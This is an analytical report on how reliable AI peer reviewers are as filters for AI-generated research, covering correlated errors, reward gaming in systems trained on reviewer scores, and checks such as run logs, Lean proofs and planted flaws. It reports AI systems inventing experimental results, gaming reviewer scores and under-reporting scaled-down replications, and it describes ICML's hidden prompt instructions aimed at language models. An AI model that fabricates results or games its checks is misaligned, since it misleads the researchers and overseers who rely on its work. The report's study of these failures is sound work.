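In the test by Baumann and colleagues, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers of the same papers. This doesn't prove that the models share errors, because two reviewers who made no errors would also agree completely.

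If each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus independent noise, the correlation between two reviewers' scores is the product of their correlations with quality. If two AI reviewers' scores each correlate at 0.7 with quality, they would therefore correlate at 0.49 with each other (0.7 × 0.7), even though the reviewers' errors are independent.

The human scores allow a rough estimate of how much this explanation accounts for. GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.26 with individual human scores, and Claude's at 0.12. Suppose quality is whatever human reviewers agree on, and their errors are independent of each other's and of the models'. Quality would then produce a correlation between the two models of about 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14, or 0.2. The rest of their 0.49 correlation would come from something the models respond to but people don't. This could be a shared bias, such as one toward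 polished text, or a real merit that people overlook.

This calculation uses only 60 papers, and Baumann and colleagues urge caution about the correlations. Papers whose errors are known in advance provide better evidence on shared errors.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through general models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Combining them helped a good deal because their misses overlapped only partly. But if the misses had been independent and every error equally hard to find, the 11 systems with published results would almost certainly have found all 100.

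The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and a statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. No system flagged either omission. This is worrying because AI-generated papers can leave out most of the experiments behind them. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the gain from combining systems may come with more rejections of sound papers.

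Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. On the astrophysics papers, the correlation between two reviewers' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, and their misses were equally correlated because every error is either detected or missed. If verdicts on whole papers were correlated this strongly, only about a quarter to a third of the papers approved by all three lenient reviewers would be sound. Part of the correlation may reflect that some errors are harder to find than others, but shared misses weaken a filter whatever their cause.

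One cause is that reviewers are missing the same information. Only one system in that test had to open the papers a manuscript cited. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while none of the other 11 systems found more than 27%.

### Panels of AI judges

Language models also share errors on simpler tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. 100 people had already judged each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

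Kohli converts the overlap between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between those errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation would not raise the number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

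*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result when models judged which of two answers was better. Ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using models from different families did not remove the shared errors. These tasks are much shorter than reviewing a paper, so the exact numbers may not apply to paper review.

Better models will not necessarily solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. A panel of newer models could make fewer mistakes overall and still gain little from having several reviewers.

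### Picking the best of many papers

A developer can have an AI research system write 100 papers and keep the one that an AI reviewer scores highest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The paper's expected quality, also measured in standard deviations above average, is 2.5 times the correlation between score and quality. If that correlation is 0.15, the paper's expected quality is only about 0.4 standard deviations above average.

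| Papers generated | Expected top score | Expected quality at a correlation of 0.15 | Expected quality at a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 100 | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| 1,000 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +1.3 |

If only the top tenth of papers by quality are sound, a paper picked at random has a 10% chance of being sound. The paper with the highest review score out of 100 has roughly an 18% chance if the correlation between score and quality is 0.15, and roughly a 38% chance if it is 0.4.

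The 0.15 is the correlation Baumann and colleagues found between AI scores and individual human scores. Because human scores are noisy, the correlation between AI scores and quality could be higher. Under the same assumptions as before, it would be about 0.4, so the table includes that value.

The model also assumes that score and quality are jointly normal, that the papers are independent, and that the correlation is the same for one system's papers as for conference submissions. The last assumption may be too favourable, because papers from one system probably differ less in quality, so the reviewer has smaller differences to detect. The relationship between score and quality could also fail to hold at the top of the scale, where high scores may come from features that raise the reviewer's scores but are unrelated to quality.

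*CycleResearcher* describes an AI system that writes papers and an AI reviewer, CycleReviewer, that gave them an average of 5.36 out of 10. When the system wrote 100 papers and kept the one with the best score, the average rose to 7.02, well above the 5.69 CycleReviewer gave to papers accepted by conferences. But human experts gave ten papers selected this way an average of only 4.8.

The gap of about 2.2 points is suggestive, but *CycleResearcher* does not give CycleReviewer's scores for those ten papers. The experts also read only selected papers, so their scores cannot show how much selection improved quality. General leniency probably does not explain the gap, since CycleReviewer seems to score real accepted papers lower than human reviewers do.

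### Training on the reviewer's score

Selection leaves the AI research system unchanged, whereas training on the reviewer's scores changes what the system writes. CycleResearcher's training had four steps:

1. The model received the reference list of a recent machine-learning paper and wrote three papers from it.
2. CycleReviewer simulated several reviewers for each paper and averaged their scores.
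3. The highest-scoring paper became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example.
4. Training made the model more likely to write text like the preferred paper and less likely to write text like the rejected one. The process then began again with the updated model.

To save time, the developers had the model make up its experimental results, so the reward could depend only on how CycleReviewer rated the paper's account of a method, not on whether the method worked.

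This training had a small measured effect. CycleReviewer gave papers from the trained model an average score of 5.36, compared with 5.12 without this stage of training, and the share it would accept rose from 30% to 35%. No experts compared papers from before and after the training, so its effect on quality is unknown.

The developers also rewarded the model for staying close to its example papers. Without that reward, the model produced repetitive text with serious errors, and its average score fell to 4.91. CycleReviewer evidently penalised obvious breakdowns in the writing, but this is weak evidence that it would also penalise subtler faults.

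In theory, training a system on a reviewer's scores could exploit the reviewer's faults far more than selection does. Selection can only pick from papers the system already writes, whereas training makes the rewarded features more common, so each round builds on the last and the model can discover other features that score well. For example, if the reviewer doesn't notice when a paper omits experiments that were run, its score doesn't discourage the system from leaving them out.

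Some systems use an AI reviewer's comments without training on them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, a reviewer criticises the novelty, rigour and direction of the work so far, and the critique shapes the system's next step. A bad critique can misdirect that run, but it doesn't change the model used in future runs.

Even without training, a system can respond to a reviewer by inventing evidence. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point after an AI rewrite. In one, the rewrite had added a section of accuracy figures for an experiment nobody had run.

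The rewrites also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529. Baumann and colleagues argue that widespread use of AI reviewers could push scientific writing towards a single style.

### Consequences for later research

Unsound papers could do more damage if AI research systems build on them. If a new study depends on two earlier results, each drawn at random from the papers that passed review, the chance that both are sound is 3% (0.18²) with the lenient reviewer, compared with 33% (0.57²) with the strict one.

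This is an argument, not an observation, and it probably overstates the danger. Researchers don't choose results at random, and they may discover that a method doesn't work as soon as they try to use it. But a small false gain on a benchmark can go unnoticed for longer, because later researchers may blame their own set-up when they can't reproduce it.

In the two long research runs with Claude Opus 4.8, subagents produced false results, but the main agent caught them each time. Most experiments on AI reviewers end with the reviewer's verdict, so they do not show how often a false result that passes review misleads another system.

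Wasted replication is a more predictable consequence. If researchers tried to replicate every paper that passed, they would make 5.5 attempts for each sound paper with the lenient reviewer (440/80) and 1.75 with the strict one (105/60). Missing records would make each attempt harder, and they are common among the AI research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed.

People have already had to spend time checking claims from automated research. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists then scrutinised how it had identified them. However, this case is not evidence that AI reviewers caused the problem.

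Misplaced trust could be most harmful in automated AI safety research. A developer might have AI systems test whether a safeguard works, have an AI reviewer check the study, and release a model based on the result. If the study is unsound, ordinary use may not reveal the mistake, because the safeguard may matter only in rare situations. Ordinary use is more likely to reveal a wrong result about a model's accuracy.

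None of the experiments described above traced an unsound safety study through to a decision about releasing a model, so this too remains an argument. But the agents in both Opus 4.8 runs showed a milder form of misplaced trust by relying too heavily on their most lenient reviewer.

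## What makes the filter more reliable?

The most reliable checks do not depend on a reviewer's opinion. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a test on new data can expose a result that came from luck, but each covers only part of what a paper claims. A stricter acceptance threshold can correct for a reviewer's leniency, but it does not help the reviewer notice flaws.

### Stricter thresholds

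The easiest way to correct for a lenient reviewer is to run it on papers of known quality and use those scores to set the acceptance threshold. This works best when a model inflates every score by roughly the same amount, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on ICLR papers.

Results for The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer suggest that when a reviewer is stricter, the papers it passes are more likely to be sound, but it also rejects more sound papers. With a neutral prompt, the reviewer was 1.9 times as likely to pass a paper that ICLR had accepted as one that ICLR had rejected. An instruction to reject when uncertain raised this ratio to 3.3. If ICLR's decisions matched soundness and 10% of arriving papers were sound, this instruction would raise the share of passing papers that are sound from 17% to 27%, but it would also raise the share of sound papers rejected from 15% to 41%.

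ICLR's decisions are a poor guide to soundness, so the operator should set the threshold for AI-generated research using papers with confirmed faults, preferably written by similar AI research systems. The operator also has to reset the threshold whenever the reviewing model changes, because a new version can be far stricter than the last, as Claude Opus 5.5 was.

### Letting a serious fault block acceptance

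OpenAI's o3 gave accepting scores to about a third of the fabricated papers whose integrity it had questioned. Under a blocking rule, a paper that the reviewer flagged for a serious fault could not pass until someone resolved the fault, however high its score.

How well the rule works depends on how accurate the flags are. Given run logs and code, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 78% of faulty projects and 30% of clean ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 papers, assuming that every unsound paper has one of the four faults tested.

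| | 100 of 1,000 papers sound | 900 of 1,000 papers sound |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound papers blocked | 705 | 78 |
| Sound papers blocked | 30 | 270 |
| Unsound papers that pass | 195 | 22 |
| Sound papers that pass | 70 | 630 |
| Share of passing papers that are sound | 26% | 97% |

When most papers are unsound, nearly all of the flags are correct, and the main drawback is the time people spend resolving 735 of them. But more than three-quarters of the flags are false alarms when most papers are sound. A blocking rule that would frustrate authors at an ordinary conference could therefore suit a stream of weak AI-generated papers.

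The rule should block a paper only for serious mistakes, which the GPT-5 checker described earlier was reasonably good at picking out. Blocking a paper for any mistake would be too strict, because that checker flagged nearly every published paper it read.

### Separate checks in place of one score

A filter could also replace the overall score with several narrow checks, such as whether test data influenced training and whether the conclusions match the tables. A paper would have to pass every check, so novelty could not make up for a missing control. Models seem to find more errors when prompted only to look for errors.

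False alarms add up across checks. If ten checks each wrongly flag 5% of sound papers, and their mistakes are independent, about 60% of sound papers clear all ten (0.95¹⁰).

Authors can also learn to satisfy a check without fixing the underlying problem. Baumann and colleagues report that an AI checklist assistant NeurIPS tested in 2024 was helpful but easy to game. They also describe a trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback updated their reviews. That figure does not measure whether fewer flawed papers got through.

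### Training reviewers on failed studies

AI models learn from a scientific literature that leaves out most failures. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Lee suggests that AI reviewers would detect more methodological errors and implausible claims if they had also seen well-documented failures, but says this is untested.

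Lee distinguishes faulty methods, such as too small a sample, from sound experiments that found no effect. Examples of sound null results might make an AI reviewer more sceptical of reported successes and therefore less lenient. It would probably need examples of faulty methods to recognise a misused test set.

In Lee's main proposed experiment, models would read the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and predict which had succeeded, with or without records of related successes and failures. This would not test reviewing directly, since a model that forecasts well may still overlook a flaw in a paper. Models might also remember the outcomes of well-known trials. Lee also suggests comparing AI reviews written with and without failed studies in the prompt, which would be a much better test.

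The main difficulty would be collecting the failures, because researchers have little reason to write them up. AI research systems such as The AI Scientist could supply many of them with little extra effort, since they discard most of their experimental attempts.

### Requiring run logs and code

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full run logs and code with every paper by an AI research system, and actively audit these records. This is the most direct way to catch faults that the paper does not reveal. In their test, an AI reviewer was much more accurate when it had these records.

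Storing the records takes few resources, but auditing them takes much more computation or expert time than reading a paper. Companies may also refuse to share code or data that they consider confidential.

Luo and colleagues caution that their method may miss misconduct that the logs don't record. Dishonest authors could also edit the logs to hide a fault. Logs are much better evidence if software outside the research system's control records each step as it happens.

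### Rerunning experiments and testing on new data

Rerunning the code can expose invented results, and AI agents could do this for far more papers than people could. But when Yu and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce published machine-learning experiments, in a 2026 study, some agents scaled the experiment down without reporting it, and some ran one too small to show the original method's advantage. An agent's failure to replicate a result may therefore be the agent's fault rather than the paper's, so the agent's work needs checking too.

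An exact rerun also repeats any mistake in the experiment's design. In the invented image-classification paper, the same settings and test images would give 91.3% again. The fault is in how the system chose the settings, so the tester needs to use images the system never had.

New data removes the bias from that choice but not the luck in the new measurement. Suppose that the old and new methods' chance errors have a correlation of 0.9. On 1,000 new images, the measured gap between them would vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which is more than the claimed gain of 0.3. For an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 14,000 images:

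(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 × (1 − 0.9) / 0.003² ≈ 14,000

The data also loses its value if the research system can submit many versions and see each score, because it can then choose the luckiest version again, so the tester has to limit the number of attempts. New data is easy to produce for an artificial task like the one Luo and colleagues invented, where a program generates the examples, but very expensive to collect for a clinical trial.

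### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can check a proof without a reviewer's opinion or new data by writing it in Lean, a programming language for theorems and proofs that lets a computer verify every step. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, all with complete Lean proofs.

OpenAI's next large release was less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

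OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). This is a small real example of an error spreading to later work.

The company revised 14 other manuscripts. It said an internal audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. However, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

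The withdrawals do not show how many of the remaining manuscripts are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not verified.

Lean also removes a selection problem that affects experiments. The best of 20 test scores overstates a method's accuracy, but earlier failed attempts don't make a valid proof less valid. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. This would help people judge the model but would not affect any theorem that Lean has verified. Selection still matters for the unverified manuscripts, because attempts on 4,000 problems offer many chances for a wrong proof to look convincing.

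### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may not be the intended one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave AI models 68 unsolved problems written in Lean and had an AI write 18 of the statements. Epoch AI warns that some may contain errors. A badly written statement could be much easier to prove than the real problem.

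The written proof may also differ from the Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who knew only that the Lean code passed might have assumed that the written proof was correct.

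Bastounis and colleagues found such mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's paper bounds the derivatives of one function using four additional derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves a weaker result. GPT-6 Astra also found this mismatch in under four minutes when they pointed it to the relevant lemma. AI could therefore help check the translation, though one success is weak evidence.

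The team does not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters more to anyone who builds on an intermediate step in the paper, because Lean may have verified a weaker version of that step.

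A correct proof can also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the 722 manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### Measured outcomes

Most research outside mathematics involves claims about data, which a formal proof cannot settle. In some cases, a direct measurement can replace the reviewer's opinion, so the reviewer's leniency has no effect on the result. For example, a tester can check a claim that an AI research system made a program faster by timing the program.

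The system may still exploit the scoring, though Huang and colleagues found that models did this far less often on narrowly specified tasks than on open-ended ones. Even a low rate can matter if a developer keeps only the best-scoring runs, because those may include runs that exploited the scoring. So the tester needs to examine how the system got its score.

A measurement may also be narrower than the paper's claim. Suppose a safeguard on an AI model blocks every attack in a test. The test shows that the safeguard works on those attacks, but someone still has to judge whether they resemble the attacks the safeguard will face in use.

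### Planting flaws in the stream

Operators can test a filter while it is in use by mixing papers with planted flaws into the real submissions and counting how many pass. This can reveal whether the filter is too lenient and whether it misses methodological flaws. Repeating the test after every model update would show whether the error rates have changed.

ICML ran a comparable test in 2026, but to detect forbidden use of AI by human reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid instructions in each submitted PDF for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a given pair was very unlikely to appear by chance.

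The hidden instructions exposed AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use it. The organisers checked every case by hand and rejected 497 papers linked to these reviewers. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

A large conference can run a planted test on every submission with very few false alarms. However, the method was public for almost the entire review period, and reviewers could easily get around it. A planted flaw would also lose its value if an AI reviewer could recognise it as artificial, so planted papers should contain the faults that AI research systems actually produce, including missing experiments. The operator also has to remove the planted papers before anyone publishes or builds on them.

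To estimate a false pass rate *p* within a margin of error *E* at 95% confidence, the operator needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*² planted papers.

| Margin of error | Papers needed if the rate is near 10% | Papers needed if the rate is near 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 93 |
| 5 points | 139 | 369 |
| 2 points | 865 | 2,305 |

### Having experts check a random sample

Experts can also review a random sample of the papers that passed. This covers faults that occur naturally, including types that nobody thought to plant. The sample shows what share of passing papers are unsound, but to estimate the false pass rate, experts must also read some of the rejected papers.

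Suppose a filter passes 600 of every 1,000 papers, and experts judge one-third of the sampled passing papers and three-quarters of the sampled rejected papers to be unsound. That implies 200 unsound papers among the 600 and 300 among the other 400, so the filter passes 200 of the 500 unsound papers, a false pass rate of 40%. Sampling about 200 papers from each group would give a margin of error of about 5 points.

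Expert time is the main resource needed. In the Nature-family study, scientists spent an average of 5.7 hours per paper rating reviewers' criticisms. At that pace, 400 papers would take nearly 2,300 hours. At Agents4Science, experts read only papers that the AI reviewers had passed, so the AI reviewers' false pass rate couldn't be estimated even if the experts' verdicts were perfect.

It can take less work to check only whether a large share of the papers that passed are unsound. If experts find no unsound papers in a random sample of 60 that passed, they can be 95% confident that the unsound share is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, they would need to check about 300 papers and find none unsound.

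Experts also miss faults. If they miss the same proportion in passing and rejected papers, their misses don't affect the estimated false pass rate. But faults that got past the AI reviewer are probably harder to spot, so experts may miss more of them and underestimate the rate. Giving experts the run logs and code should reduce this problem.

### What conference rules cover

Conference rules on AI reviewing vary widely. Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 let reviewers use language models to write reviews, while NeurIPS 2025 banned their use for core reviewing tasks.

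ICML used two policies in 2026. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models. Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper, find related work and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or identify its strengths and weaknesses. Authors could require Policy A for their papers or allow Policy B. ICML said area chairs could not use generative AI in any form for their work.

If reviewers comply, these policies keep an AI reviewer's leniency out of the scores. But they forbid asking a model to find errors, which current models may do better than people. Both policies also let reviewers skip the supplementary material, where code and run logs would naturally go, so they do little about hidden faults.

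ICML also reserved the right to assign some reviewers to a policy at random and compare their scores. The organisers said they would compensate for any systematic difference. This could correct inflated scores from reviewers who use AI, but it would not reveal errors that both groups miss.

Compliance is hard to check. Baumann and colleagues call ICML's framework impossible to enforce, and the hidden instructions probably caught only careless violations. The argmin blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* objects that only 74 of 500 reviewers answered the final survey behind the policies. It also argues that more rules make reviewing more mechanical, and so easier to hand to a language model.

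The rules for authors mainly address volume and cheating. ICML allowed authors to use language models in their writing and research, but banned hidden instructions to AI reviewers. It also treated an author's other submissions as prior work, to counter "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. This could discourage the user of an AI research system from submitting many near-copies, but it does not test whether any of the papers are sound.

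Mathematicians have asked for some of the missing evidence. An independent advisory group urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI consulted the group before its October release and published estimates of the computation, but not the model's name or the prompts.
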